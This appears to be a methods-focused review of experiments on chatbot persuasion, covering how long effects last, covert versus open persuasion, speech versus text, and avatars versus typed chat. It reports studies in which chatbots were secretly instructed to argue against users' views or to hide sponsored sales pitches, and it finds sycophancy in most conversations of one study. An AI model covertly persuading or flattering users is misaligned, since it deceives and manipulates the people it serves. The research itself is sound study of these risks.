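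Neither chatbot did much better than the text on beliefs, intentions or self-reported behaviour. Two results were statistically significant. Appeals to the future self in the personalised chat slightly raised people's intentions to act (p = 0.04), and the standard chatbot slightly raised scores on a scale of sustainable consumption (p = 0.034). With this many outcomes and strategies, two such results would be likely even if the chatbots made no difference.

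The design made large effects unlikely. The comparison group read a persuasive text, so the study measured only what conversation added to that text. The conversations had only five rounds, and in the personalised version the first two were questions about things like age and hobbies. The study measured behaviour by asking people how much single-use plastic they used, which can't change during a survey. A purchase or a diary kept over the following weeks would have been a better test.

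The same study shows that testing a chatbot on simulated people first can be misleading. The researchers repeated the experiment with LLMs playing the participants. On sustainable consumption, real people moved by 1.7% of the scale, simulated versions of the same people by 14%, and invented characters by 25%. A team that planned its sample size around the simulated effect would recruit far too few participants.

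### What remains after five to ten months

A change of opinion that lasts only an hour matters little to an election months away. In 2025, Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people one month after they had talked with GPT-4o and found that 36% to 42% of the immediate effect remained. In the 2026 study, the team waited much longer before inviting everyone from all four experiments to another survey in September 2026.

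In Studies 1 to 3, which measured opinions about policy, 2,782 people returned, about 69% of the original participants. Their conversations were five to ten months earlier, with a median of ten. Return rates did not differ between people who had talked with an AI and people who had talked with a human. The table compares the immediate and later effects of the same conversations.

| Persuader | Immediate effect | Effect at follow-up | 95% confidence interval at follow-up |
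|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 12.9 points | 1.9 points | 0.4 to 3.3 |
| Humans | 7.3 points | 0.4 points | −1.1 to 1.9 |
| AI's lead | 5.6 points | 1.5 points | 0.5 to 2.4 |

About 14% of the AI's effect remained. Most of the loss probably came early, because an effect that kept shrinking to 40% of its size every month would fall to about 1% after five months and practically nothing after ten. Plausibly, most people drift back within weeks, while a few keep all or part of their change in opinion. However, the one-month and ten-month figures come from different experiments with different models, so they can't establish the exact shape of the decline.

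The AI's effect did not fade faster than the human persuaders' effect. Some psychological theories predict that it would, because people who receive long replies within a second have little time to weigh them, and opinions formed with little thought tend not to last. The test is imprecise, as the interval for the human effect runs from zero to about a quarter of the original 7.3 points.

Hackenburg and colleagues did not preregister the follow-up, so they decided to run it after seeing the main results. However, they reused their preregistered statistical models and changed only the outcome, which limited their freedom to search for a favourable result. AI's lead over humans also held when they adjusted for differences in who returned. But the lower end of the interval for AI's remaining effect is only 0.4 points, so an independent team should repeat the follow-up before anyone relies on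 the figure of 1.9.

The effect on donations did not measurably last. About four and a half months after Study 4, participants received another £1 bonus and the same choice. Neither people who had talked with Claude nor those who had talked with a canvasser gave detectably more than the control group. The difference between Claude and the canvassers was 1.4 pence (−2.2 to 5.0).

The experiment could easily have missed a small lasting effect on donations, so this doesn't mean that donations fade faster than opinions. If 14% of Claude's original effect had lasted, it would have been worth about 3 pence. The margin of error on the original effect was almost 5 pence, mainly because the control group had only 341 people, and a follow-up with fewer people would be less precise.

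A fading effect may not matter much to a charity seeking donations or signatures, because these still count after the effect has gone. Lasting effects matter more when people decide later, as with a vote.

### Eight weeks of covert argument

All of these experiments put people in front of a persuader. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, instead gave people a chatbot for eight weeks and let them decide what to talk about. They randomly assigned 3,160 participants to three groups:

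- One group used a chatbot that secretly argued against their existing view on an economic policy, but only when the subject came up naturally.
- Another group used the same kind of chatbot without any changes.
- The third group used the unchanged chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation.

The covert chatbot shifted attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, and the open conversation shifted them by 0.36. On a simple question about whether people supported the policy, the covert chatbot shifted answers by 1 percentage point and the open conversation by 21. The larger shift is close to the 20.3 points that Chen and colleagues found for chatbots arguing about immigration in a survey.

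If the three groups were equal in size and earlier attitudes correlated at 0.8 with later ones, the estimated covert effect of 0.034 would have a margin of error of about 0.05. The true effect could then be zero, or more than twice the estimate. Even at the upper end of that range, it would be less than a quarter of the effect of the open conversation.

Secrecy is only one of several differences between the groups, so the tenfold gap does not show that persuasion works ten times better in the open. The largest difference is probably how much argument people heard. Everyone who had the open conversation heard a case against their view. Someone in the covert group who used the chatbot for recipes and emails for eight weeks might never have mentioned the policy, but would still count in the group's average.

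A simple calculation shows how much this could matter:

average effect = share of people who heard the argument × effect on those people

An average effect of 0.034 could mean that covert persuasion is powerful but rare, or that it is common but weak. If a covert exchange were as persuasive as the open conversation, about 9% of the group would have had one (0.034 ÷ 0.36). If half the group had one, the effect on those people would be only about 0.07. To tell which is the case, researchers would need to count how often the policy came up and measure how much the chatbot then wrote about it.

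Timing also differed, because the open conversation came after the weeks of ordinary use, while the covert arguments could have come at any point in the eight weeks and their effect could have had time to fade. If they came a month before the final survey on average and their effect faded as in the 2025 follow-up, about 40% of it would remain. That would reduce 0.36 to about 0.14, which is still four times the effect the researchers found, so fading alone is unlikely to explain the gap.

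The kind of conversation also affects how much a chatbot can argue. When someone asks for help with a household budget, a chatbot trying to persuade them covertly can add only a sentence or two about taxes before the attempt becomes obvious. In an openly persuasive conversation about a policy, the chatbot can respond to objections and add new evidence with each reply.

Openness by itself probably did not increase persuasion. Announcing the AI's aim made no detectable difference in the conspiracy study by Costello and colleagues, and the fuller disclosure tested by Rauchfleisch and Jungherr was estimated to reduce persuasion on all 60 of their policy issues.

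The limits that secrecy puts on the chatbot are more likely to matter. In the book experiment by Salvi and colleagues, a chatbot told to hide its sales pitch added 13.8 points to sponsored choices, about 40% of the 34.4 points added by one without that instruction. The covert political chatbot had only about 9% of the effect of the open version. The tasks are very different, but one obvious reason for the gap is that every participant in the book experiment had to talk about books.

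An experiment could separate these explanations by having everyone discuss the policy once, for the same length of time, with a chatbot randomly assigned to argue openly or covertly. Another group could choose whether to accept an invitation to an openly persuasive conversation.

### A natural chat format is not the same as ordinary use

Havin and Kleinman (2025), in *Can (A)I Change Your Mind?*, made the conversation more natural. Their 200 participants considered five questions about Israeli public policy in Hebrew, such as whether to tax foods high in saturated fat. Half discussed them on Telegram, an ordinary messaging app, where either side could send several messages in a row. The other half read short paragraphs. In each format, the arguments came either from another person or from GPT-4, and participants knew which. In the Telegram conversations, a second model shortened GPT-4's messages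 and matched them to the participant's style.

People changed 19.2% of their yes-or-no answers after talking with the bot and 23.6% after talking with a person. The figures for the written paragraphs were 18.4% for the bot and 21.2% for people. None of the differences was significant. With 50 people answering five questions in each group, the experiment could reliably detect only differences of about ten percentage points or more.

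These percentages do not measure a persuasive effect, because no group answered the questions twice without a conversation or a text in between. The paper treats the changes as significant because the confidence intervals exclude zero, but a share of changed answers can't be negative and is usually above zero even without persuasion.

The pattern of changed answers provides better evidence. The bot argued for randomly chosen positions, and people in the conversations were more likely to change an answer when the bot had disagreed with them than when it had agreed, which suggests that the arguments had some influence. The study had no follow-up.

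The format resembled ordinary use, but participants didn't choose to talk about politics. The researchers asked everyone to cover all five topics, and the software sent a reminder after five minutes of silence. The study therefore suggests that people can be influenced in a familiar app and in a language other than English, but it can't show whether they would start or continue such a conversation on their own.

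### The dispute over real-world influence

Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the risk to democracies, because a chatbot can't force anyone into an openly persuasive conversation. Others had made a similar point before a field experiment supported it. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, a 2025 paper by Chen, Kalla and others, divides persuasion into receiving a message and accepting it. Survey experiments measure acceptance but largely guarantee that people receive the message. That paper's own experiment required participants to stay on the page for at least 30 seconds before continuing. In *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach*, Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026) likewise note that most research in this area relies on enforced exposure and doesn't ask whether people regard such outreach as legitimate.

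Felix Simon, who studies the social effects of AI at Oxford, accepts that AI systems are persuasive, but argues in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* (Simon, 2026) that it may be harder to turn this ability into real influence. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, goes further and says that study results do not carry over to the real world. Tadepalli argues that every campaign and intelligence agency can now use these models, so if they were so powerful, we should be able to see their effects.

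The absence of visible effects is fairly weak evidence. If a chatbot moved an election by half a point, no one could separate its effect from those of the news, the candidates and the advertising. Researchers learned how small the effects of political adverts are by running randomised experiments, and they need the same method for chatbots. The eight-week experiment is therefore the best evidence on the sceptical side, but it covers only one policy and one way of using a chatbot, and it tested covert persuasion rather than an open campaign.

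On the other hand, Hackenburg and colleagues point to how widely people already use these systems. Hundreds of millions of people talk with general-purpose chatbots every week, sometimes about politics. US campaigns send billions of text messages each election cycle, and some reportedly now use AI to carry on the conversation when a voter replies. According to CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026), campaigns are trying AI texting to hear from more voters and sometimes to persuade them. A small lasting effect could also add up over many conversations.

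These facts show that campaigns can reach people, but not that they persuade them. Nobody has yet shown that the effects of repeated conversations accumulate, and Hackenburg and colleagues list this as a question for future research. People used the covert chatbot repeatedly over eight weeks with very little effect, although the subject may have come up only a few times. Hackenburg and colleagues also note that the number of people who see a message usually varies much more than its persuasiveness.

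The strongest evidence that influence could reach ordinary users comes from research on shopping. A person who asks a chatbot which book to read has already agreed to hear its recommendation, so the seller doesn't have to start a conversation about the product. The same would be true of someone asking a chatbot whom to vote for. Salvi and colleagues paid their participants and gave them the task, but asking for shopping advice is much closer to how people already use chatbots than debating a policy that a researcher has chosen.

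Much of the disagreement is about how many people would take part. Suppose a campaign texts voters and 5% of them have a full conversation with its AI. If the effect on those people is 12.9 points, the average across everyone who received the text is about 0.65 points. If the campaign does this ten months before the election and 14% of the effect remains, the average is about 0.09 points. If 50% take part the day before the vote, it is about 6.5 points. The 12.9-point effect comes from the survey experiments, while the 5% and 50% are invented for illustration.

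These averages also hold only if people who reply are as easy to persuade as survey participants. Those who reply may be more interested in politics, and Lin and colleagues found smaller effects among people who were. A campaign could test all of this at once by sending an AI text to a random selection of voters on its list and later surveying the whole list, including everyone who ignored the message. The difference between the two groups would be the effect of the campaign's chatbot in ordinary use.

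## Testing spoken conversation

The experiments on petitions, donations and policy used typed conversation, but people can also argue aloud with a chatbot on a phone or laptop. Most experiments with spoken chatbots don't randomly assign some participants to type instead, so they can show that a talking chatbot changes minds but not that it changes them more than a typed one would.

### A spoken argument about feminism

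Frantzi, Hogan and colleagues (2026) tested spoken conversation in *The AI's Poker Face*, without a text group for comparison. They asked 616 people in the UK whether feminism had gone too far, on a scale from 0 (not far enough) to 10 (too far), then randomly assigned them to four groups. Three groups talked with GPT-4o for up to 12 minutes, by speech alone, and could interrupt it. One version of the model supported the view that feminism had not gone far enough, another that it had gone too far, and a third had no assigned side. The researchers told the first two versions to keep their position "if tenable", but did not tell any version to persuade. The control group recorded a short audio clip of their own views instead.

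The table shows how far each version moved people compared with the control group. Negative numbers are shifts toward "not far enough".

| Version of the chatbot | Shift on the 0–10 scale | 95% confidence interval | Standardised effect (d) |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Not far enough" | −0.96 | −1.29 to −0.64 | 0.36 |
| No assigned side | −0.37 | −0.66 to −0.09 | 0.14 |
| "Too far" | +0.38 | 0.14 to 0.62 | 0.14 |

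These shifts are for someone who started at 5, the middle of the scale. The "not far enough" version had a larger effect on people who disagreed with it, about 0.25 points more for each point they started above 5. Someone who started at 8 would move by about 0.96 + 3 × 0.25, or 1.7 points. People who start near 0 have little room to move further down, but the results were similar when the researchers excluded people near the ends of the scale.

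The largest shift would be 9.6 points on a 100-point scale. In 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues found an effect of 12.9 points for text-based AI, but they used other topics and newer models, and told the models to persuade. The difference is therefore not evidence that speech is less persuasive than text.

The control group spent time thinking about feminism but didn't talk with an agent, so some of each shift could come from spending ten minutes with a cheerful voice. This can't explain the 1.34-point difference between the two opposing versions, which used the same voice. The final question reminded people of their conversation or recording before asking for their opinion again, which may have encouraged some to report a change. The researchers did not follow up later.

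Dropout is a more serious problem. Of the 870 people who passed the first attention check, 254 are missing from the analysis. Of those, 107 never opened the voice application and 92 opened it but had no conversation. The researchers think technical problems caused most of the losses. The difference in dropout between groups fell just short of significance (p = 0.064), and the control group didn't need a working connection to the agent. A typed comparison group would have the same advantage over a spoken one.

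### Why one side had a larger effect

The chatbot with no assigned side still moved people toward "not far enough", so GPT-4o seems to have leaned that way by default. Measured from that chatbot instead of from the control group, the "not far enough" instruction moved people by −0.59 points (−0.96 + 0.37) and the "too far" instruction by +0.75 (0.38 + 0.37). By this measure, the two effects were roughly similar in size.

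Both comparisons are valid. Comparison with the control group measures the effect of the whole conversation, including the model's default lean, while comparison with the chatbot given no side to argue measures only what the instruction added. Researchers who use an uninstructed chatbot discussing the same topic as their control can't assume that it is neutral.

Frantzi and colleagues suggest that the model argues better for positions it already leans toward. They used another model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, to code the transcripts, and its codes matched a human coder's about 92% of the time on 19 test transcripts. The "not far enough" version introduced new evidence in 98% of conversations, compared with 88% for the "too far" version. The "too far" version hedged in 89% of conversations and dodged an argument by changing the subject in 55%. The other two versions hedged in at most 66% and dodged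 in at most 27%.

The chatbots differed most in how often they addressed the initial reasons of people who disagreed with them. The "not far enough" version did so in 83% of conversations, and the "too far" version in only 25%. This fits the researchers' explanation, but they did not randomise how the chatbot argued. They also note that the "too far" position may have fewer widely accepted arguments, and that participants may feel social pressure to support feminism. None of these explanations depends on speech, so a typed version might have produced the same pattern.

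### Agreeing with the user

The researchers also checked for sycophancy, meaning so much praise, softening and agreement that the chatbot never seriously challenges the person. They found it in 87% to 98% of conversations, depending on the version. A chatbot could count as sycophantic even when it argued against the person's view, because the coding covered how it spoke as well as which side it took.

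Sycophancy was not linked to opinion change (an estimated difference of −0.05 points). But on scales from 0 to 10, people whose chatbot was sycophantic rated its arguments as 2.7 points closer to their own beliefs and the conversation as 1.7 points more persuasive. They also felt more positive afterwards. If the study had measured persuasion only by asking people how persuasive the agent was, sycophancy would have appeared to be effective.

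However, the lack of a link between sycophancy and opinion change is only weak evidence that sycophancy has no effect. Only about 40 of the 452 conversations were not sycophantic, so the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.54 to 0.44 points. That range includes an effect as large as that of the whole "too far" conversation. The chatbot's behaviour also depended partly on what people said to it, so randomly assigning people to a flattering or a blunt version would be a better test.

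The coding is based on transcripts, so it could not capture anything in the sound of the voice. The speech software was instructed to speak in a "cheerful positive tone" in every conversation, so the experiment can show how people respond to a cheerful synthetic speaker, but not whether the cheerfulness helped.

### Male and female voices on the telephone

*The Sound of Persuasion*, an experiment from Brigham Young University, compared male-sounding and female-sounding AI voices but did not compare voice with text. In the experiment, 4,300 people talked by phone with an AI agent that tried to change their view on an assigned political topic. The software chose the agent's voice at random, and the prompt was the same for both voices.

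Earlier research found gender gaps in political persuasion, but men and women tend to argue differently as well as sound different. Using the same prompt for both voices separates these two factors, since the agent starts with the same strategy whichever voice it has. Its exact words can still vary, because people may speak differently to a man's voice than to a woman's and the model replies to what they say. Any resulting difference in wording is part of the effect of the voice.

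Overall, the male and female voices were about equally persuasive. If the 4,300 people were split evenly and all included in the analysis, the study had 80% power to detect a difference of d = 0.09 (about 2 points on a 100-point scale with a standard deviation of 25), even without adjusting for earlier opinions. A large overall advantage for either voice is therefore unlikely.

Female voices did worse when they took political positions that conflicted with gender stereotypes, but male voices did not. This is compatible with the overall result. For example, if half the positions conflicted with stereotypes and the penalty on those was 2 points, the average difference across all positions would be only 1 point, which the experiment would probably not detect.

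The choice of voice could therefore distort a comparison between speech and text. A team that used one female voice to argue for positions at odds with the stereotype might conclude that speech is less persuasive than text, when people were really reacting to that voice on those topics. Using several voices of each kind, on a range of positions, would reduce this risk.

### Spoken AI compared with human speakers

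OpenAI tested GPT-4o's persuasiveness in both text and speech before releasing its voice mode, but used different methods for each, so there was no text group to compare with the spoken one. In the voice tests, reported in OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024), more than 3,800 people in US states without a competitive Senate race either listened to a recorded clip of the AI or a human, or had a conversation with one of them. OpenAI measured participants' hypothetical party preferences.

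The AI's clips were 78% as effective as the human clips, and its conversations were 65% as effective as human conversations. When OpenAI surveyed people again a week later, the effects were close to zero, at 0.8% for AI conversations and −0.72% for AI clips. The researchers played people recordings supporting the other side only after this survey, so the recordings did not cause the fading.

In the text tests, OpenAI compared GPT-4o's articles and chatbots with articles by professional writers and measured opinions on selected political topics. The AI was more persuasive than the human writing in 3 of 12 comparisons, but not overall. OpenAI rated the persuasion risk of text as medium, by a narrow margin, and that of voice as low.

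Those ratings don't establish that text is more persuasive than speech, because the text and voice tests measured different outcomes and compared the chatbots with different kinds of human work. A chatbot could look weaker in speech because a live human speaker is harder to beat than a written article. The results also date from 2024, before AI became much more persuasive than humans in text, and only a new test could show whether the same is now true in speech.

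### A small audio group that could also read

Moore and colleagues had both a text group and an audio group, but the two can't be compared as if participants had been randomly assigned to them. The researchers recruited some of their groups at different times and filled them by quota, so a difference between audio and text could come from who took part or when. They caution readers about comparing groups.

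The study's main aim was to trace how beliefs change during a conversation. People rated a claim such as "Social media are making people stupid" from 0 to 100. GPT-5 then argued against their position, and they rated the claim again after each of its messages. The audio group had 24 people and the standard text group had 32. A third group of 106 discussed a personal decision by text. The study had 171 participants in total, which leaves only nine for the control group, who discussed an unrelated topic.

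All three persuasive groups moved significantly further than the control group, with a p-value of 0.002 for audio and below 0.001 for standard text. The smaller p-value does not mean that text worked better, because p-values depend on the number of people and the spread of their answers as well as the size of the effect. The text group was larger, so its p-value would tend to be smaller even if both formats were equally persuasive.

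Random assignment would not have solved the problem of size. For two groups of unequal size, the smallest difference that a study can detect with 80% power is:

d = 2.80 × √(1/24 + 1/32) ≈ 0.76

On a scale with a standard deviation of 25, that is 19 points, which is larger than the effect of most typed chatbots. Adjusting for people's earlier opinions would lower this figure, but probably not enough to make a difference of a few points detectable.

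Another problem is that the audio group also saw a transcript on screen, so the comparison tested the effect of adding speech to text, not of replacing text with speech. Some participants may have read the whole transcript and ignored the voice. Showing the transcript to a random half of a larger audio group would measure its effect.

The study does support the narrower conclusion that people can change their minds after a spoken conversation with a current model, at least when they can also read along. Across the study, about half of the people whose beliefs the researchers traced barely changed their views, while the rest shifted a lot early on and then moved partly back. The repeated ratings that revealed this could also be useful in a larger voice experiment, because speech and text could produce the same final opinion through different patterns of change. However, asking for a rating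 after every message can change how people respond, and it interrupts the flow of a spoken conversation.

### Voice assistants before current LLMs

Before today's LLMs were available, marketing researchers compared voice-based and text-based virtual assistants in *Is voice really persuasive?* (2022), published in Internet Research. The study is most useful here for the two mechanisms it proposed, human-likeness and cognitive load (the mental effort a task requires).

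Human-likeness should favour voice, because pitch, rhythm and emphasis may make a machine seem more like a person. Cognitive load is more likely to work against voice. A reader can slow down or reread a sentence, but a listener has to keep up with the speaker and remember what came before. A listener who loses track of a good argument is less likely to find it convincing, although a listener under strain might also fail to notice that an argument is bad.

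If voice increases both human-likeness and mental effort, the two effects could cancel out. Measuring both, as well as the final opinion, can help detect this. These measures are weaker evidence than random assignment, because liking a recommendation may lead a person to describe the assistant as more human.

The older experiments do not agree on which format works better. Voorveld and Araujo, in *How Social Cues in Virtual Assistants Influence Concerns and Persuasion*, gave 180 people a scenario in which an assistant made a recommendation through a smart speaker, a phone's voice or text on a phone screen. The text recommendation was the most persuasive, and the smart speaker raised the most concern about security. With both phone versions, the study could compare voice and text without also changing the device. But participants responded to a scenario rather than having their own conversation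 with an assistant.

*Examining the persuasiveness of text and voice agents* (2024) found the opposite with 212 people and an agent that recommended a camera. The voice agent was more persuasive than the text agent when its emphasis and intonation matched what the listener already knew. People usually stress the new information in a sentence, so a speaker who has already mentioned the camera would stress "waterproof" in "the camera is waterproof". The voice agent's advantage was linked to people seeing it as more human-like and more personal.

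Speech quality might explain some of the disagreement. In *Text vs. Voice*, Iglesias and Packard (2023) randomly assigned 251 people to read or hear a greeting from an AI assistant for an imagined online grocery shop. The spoken version used Google Translate's speech function, which the researchers describe as moderately machine-like. People who read the greeting were more willing to share personal information than those who heard it (an average of 4.21 versus 3.78 on a seven-point scale, p = 0.04).

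Iglesias and Packard argue that people see text as the natural way for a machine to communicate, and that AI agents might therefore influence people more by text than by voice. However, they measured willingness to disclose information, which is different from persuasion. Someone might hesitate to tell an AI agent personal details aloud because it could mishear them, but still find its spoken advice convincing. They recognised the risk of mishearing and added human assistants to their next study to account for it.

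A comparison of voice and text can also vary the source of the advice. *Effects of voice assistant recommendations on consumer behaviour* compared written reviews by other consumers with recommendations spoken by a virtual assistant. Shoppers might trust the reviews more because other customers wrote them, or the assistant more because it seems impartial. Having the assistant read the same reviews aloud would be a fairer test of voice.

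### Few direct tests with current models

Very few randomised experiments measure persuasion by comparing spoken and typed versions of the same current LLM, without a visible figure. Frantzi and colleagues describe the evidence comparing voice and text agents as sparse, and the only comparison with text they cite is the camera experiment. So it is still unclear whether speaking makes a current chatbot more or less persuasive.

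A larger study, *Voice-based debate with an AI adversary is associated with increased divergent ideation* (Jain and Wang, 2026), analysed 957 spoken and typed debates between university students and an AI opponent. Spoken debates were wordier and more repetitive than typed ones, but the students who spoke also explored a wider range of ideas. Jain and Wang report this as an association, and they did not measure whether the AI changed anyone's mind.

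Their results still matter for persuasion experiments because they suggest that the participant's side of the conversation changes too. A person who talks at length may give the chatbot more reasons to respond to, or may leave it less time to present its own arguments. Recordings and word counts for both sides would help show which happens.

Hackenburg and colleagues note that speech differs from text in more than how fast it delivers information, so testing a typed chatbot with short, slow replies can't replace testing a spoken one.

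The feminism experiment can help a team plan a direct test, because it gives an idea of r, the correlation between earlier and later opinions. In the control group, r was 0.94. But a comparison between speech and text involves two groups that a chatbot has tried to persuade, and persuasion moves some people more than others, which lowers the correlation. For the "not far enough" group, r can be calculated from the standard deviations of the earlier opinions (2.73), the later opinions (2.73) and the changes (1.84):

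r = (2.73² + 2.73² − 1.84²) ÷ (2 × 2.73 × 2.73) ≈ 0.77

A team trying to detect a difference of d = 0.08 between speech and text would plan for about 285 people per group if it used the control group's correlation. It would need about 990 per group based on the persuaded group's correlation. If 29% of people dropped out, as in the feminism experiment, the team would have to start with about 1,400 per group to finish with 990.

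A smaller study with 150 people in each group, similar to the groups in the feminism experiment, could only detect a difference between speech and text of about 0.56 points or more on the 0–10 scale. That is more than half the effect of the "not far enough" conversation.

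## Testing avatars, virtual reality and robots against typed chat

Researchers have often asked whether people enjoy talking with a chatbot that appears as an avatar or robot, and less often whether its appearance changes what they think or do. Poonsiriwong and Pataranutaporn measured choices and attitudes, and included both a typed chatbot and a group with no conversation, so their experiment is the best starting point for judging whether embodiment affects persuasion.

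### A whale, two celebrities and an ordinary woman

The researchers randomly assigned 576 American adults to six groups of 94 to 100 people. Four groups each talked aloud with a different avatar: a beluga whale, a simulated Greta Thunberg, a simulated Emma Watson or an unnamed woman. The fifth group typed messages to a chatbot, and the sixth had no conversation.

The avatars had different scripts as well as different looks. The whale spoke as a witness to climate change in the Arctic and described the water as "warmer than when I was a young whale". The Thunberg avatar's prompt emphasised living by one's values and acting together, while the Watson avatar's emphasised warmth and small, manageable steps. The unnamed woman and the typed chatbot were ordinary characters with no such strategy.

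Before and after the conversation, participants did a short shopping task on screen. They picked one product from each of four pairs (fruit, shampoo, snacks and soap). The two products in a pair had the same price, but one had less packaging. The score was the number of times they picked the product with less packaging, from 0 to 4.

### Shopping choices

The second column of this table shows how much each group's average score rose. The other columns compare the groups after adjusting for starting scores and personal characteristics.

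| Group | Rise in score | Difference from no conversation | Difference from typed chatbot (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whale | 1.00 | 0.49 | 0.51 (0.23 to 0.80) |
| Thunberg avatar | 1.07 | 0.61 | 0.60 (0.32 to 0.89) |
| Watson avatar | 0.89 | 0.48 | 0.50 (0.22 to 0.80) |
| Unnamed woman | 0.94 | 0.40 | 0.40 (0.10 to 0.67) |
| Typed chatbot | 0.62 | 0.00 | – |
| No conversation | 0.57 | – | – |

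All four avatars did better than the typed chatbot, with no significant difference among the avatars (p = 0.50). The fairest comparison is between the two ordinary characters. People who talked with the woman chose on average 0.398 more low-packaging products than people who typed (interval 0.103 to 0.674). This is equivalent to about 40 in every 100 people switching one of their four products, though the interval runs from 10 to 67 in every 100.

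The typed chatbot had no detectable effect. Its group scored 0.002 higher than the group with no conversation (−0.276 to 0.279), so almost all of its 0.62 rise was probably due to practice. Comparing the avatar directly with text, which is necessary to show that one works better than the other, therefore gives nearly the same result as comparing the avatar with no conversation.

### Attitudes, intentions and donations

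The avatars' advantage was much less consistent on other outcomes. The researchers measured environmental attitudes with six questions on a scale from 1 to 7. The unnamed woman beat the typed chatbot by only 0.11 points, which was not significant (−0.08 to 0.29). The other three avatars did beat the chatbot, the whale by 0.41 points, the Thunberg avatar by 0.27 and the Watson avatar by 0.20. But after the researchers corrected for multiple tests, only the whale also beat having no conversation.

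The whale moved attitudes by 0.31 points more than the unnamed woman did, although people talked with both through the same interface. The change in attitudes therefore seems to depend on the character and what it talked about. The change in shopping choices appeared with every avatar, so it is more likely to come from something the avatars shared.

People who talked with the whale or the Thunberg avatar were more likely to say they would choose refillable products in the following week. Only the whale's effect on refills (0.67 points on a seven-point scale) remained significant under the strictest correction for multiple tests. No agent significantly changed how much people planned to eat meat or travel by private transport that week.

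Talking to an agent had no clear effect on donations or sharing. Participants said what percentage of a study bonus they would give to a climate cause, and the average for each agent's group was within 2.3 percentage points of the average for the group with no conversation. Willingness to share climate information differed by less than 0.05 points on a seven-point scale. The researchers also found no significant differences in climate denial, in how distant climate change felt or in support for climate policies.

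This pattern makes sense if the conversations mainly drew attention to packaging, since an avatar talking about refill pouches gives people little reason to donate. The typed chatbots' effect in Massachusetts was also weaker on less closely related questions.

### The whale two months later

About two months after the first conversation, 287 participants did the shopping task again before another session with the same agent. The whale group scored 0.66 higher than the group with no conversation (0.22 to 1.10). The estimated differences were 0.26 to 0.45 for the other avatars and −0.05 for the typed chatbot, and none of these was significant. No group had significantly better environmental attitudes than the group with no conversation.

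The extra session offered in between makes this weaker evidence of a lasting effect than it looks. The scores of the people who returned also follow an odd pattern:

| Group | Before first conversation | Just after it | Two months later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whale | 2.02 | 2.86 | 3.24 |
| Unnamed woman | 2.02 | 3.07 | 2.93 |
| Typed chatbot | 2.08 | 2.63 | 2.67 |
| No conversation | 1.98 | 2.56 | 2.71 |

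The effect of a single conversation normally shrinks with time, but the whale group's lead over the group with no conversation grew from 0.30 to 0.53. The extra session could explain the increase, and so could chance, since only 50 people from the whale group returned. When the researchers adjusted for people's scores just after the first conversation, the lead fell to 0.44 and was no longer significant after correction (q = 0.07).

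The data also do not show that a whale avatar works better than a human one. In an exploratory test, the whale group scored 0.71 higher at follow-up than the typed chatbot group. It scored 0.33 higher than the average of the other three avatar groups, but the interval just included zero (−0.01 to 0.66).

Some participants did remember their conversation while shopping. One person in the whale group wrote that they now thought about refills whenever they bought something. But a participant who had talked with the unnamed woman reported starting to use a refillable cup, so such reports weren't unique to the whale group.

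In the follow-up, half of the whale group already had the maximum score of 4 on the task before the final session, so that session had little room to raise the group's scores. A longer task, with more pairs and harder choices, would have avoided this ceiling.

### Credibility does not explain the advantage

An agent with a face and a voice might be more persuasive because it seems more credible. To test this, the researchers asked participants to rate their agent's attractiveness, trustworthiness and expertise, and combined the ratings into a credibility score from 1 to 7. The whale averaged 5.32, the Watson avatar 5.00 and the Thunberg avatar 4.74. The unnamed woman and the typed chatbot both averaged 4.69.

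Adding a voice and a picture to an ordinary character changed people's choices without making the character more credible, so differences in credibility can't explain the 0.398-point gap between the two.

The researchers also estimated how much of each avatar's advantage over text went along with higher credibility. The calculation multiplies two numbers:

share linked to credibility = a × b

The effect through credibility is estimated as a × b, where a is how much more credible the avatar seemed than the typed chatbot, and b is how much higher people scored on the shopping task for each extra point of credibility. For the whale, this came to 0.125 products, about a quarter of its total advantage of 0.506. The whale's average credibility rating was 0.63 points above the chatbot's, which implies that b was about 0.2. The Thunberg avatar had the largest effect on choices, but it was rated only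 0.05 points more credible than the chatbot, so its effect through credibility was close to zero.

Even for the whale, this doesn't show that credibility caused the change. The researchers randomised the agents but not how credible people found them, and they measured credibility after the conversation. People might have rated the whale as more credible because it had persuaded them.

People may also have understood the questions differently for different agents. They gave the typed chatbot, which had no body, an average attractiveness rating of 5.02, and the visible woman 5.00. The researchers advise caution in comparing a whale, two celebrities and a chatbot on one scale.

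### Why the typed chatbot did so badly

Typed chatbots moved opinions by several points or more in earlier experiments, so it is surprising that this one had no effect. The agents' instructions probably explain part of the result. Every agent could mention once that refill pouches use less plastic than bottles, but gave other figures only when the participant asked for them. This restriction removed much of what makes typed chatbots persuasive. In the conspiracy experiments by Costello and colleagues, a chatbot that argued without evidence lost about two-thirds of its effect.

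The conversations were also short, averaging 5.8 minutes across the first and final sessions, against a required minimum of five. The transcripts average around 1,000 tokens, or roughly 750 words from both sides together. In the 2026 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, the AI alone wrote about 1,800 words in a typical conversation about policy.

The typed chatbot used much of its limited space to ask questions. The researchers used an automated classifier to label the persuasion techniques in each agent's messages. It labelled 84% of the chatbot's passages as encouraging reflection, for example by asking whether the person ever thought about packaging. Argyle and colleagues had found that this kind of interview tended to be the weakest of their approaches.

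Limiting the facts was a reasonable way to keep the avatar and the chatbot similar, but it means the experiment suggests only that a talking avatar is more persuasive than typed chat in a short conversation with few facts. It can't show whether the avatar would beat a chatbot that writes 300-word replies full of evidence.

### What else differed between the avatar and the chatbot

The comparison between the unnamed woman and the typed chatbot tested voice and face together, and the face may have contributed less than the word "avatar" suggests. Poonsiriwong and Pataranutaporn describe the pictures as static in their account of the computing resources they used, so participants seem to have talked with a voice accompanied by a still portrait. If so, much of the advantage could come from speech, but confirming this would require an experiment that adds the voice and the picture separately.

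The two agents also used different wording. According to the classifier, the unnamed woman gave first-person testimony in 10% of her passages, compared with 2% for the typed chatbot, and encouraged reflection less often (72% against 84%). No human checked the classifier's labels, so these figures are only a rough guide. The paper names Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the model behind the typed replies. It names ElevenLabs as the supplier of the avatars' speech system but doesn't name the LLM that wrote their replies, so the two agents may have run on different models.

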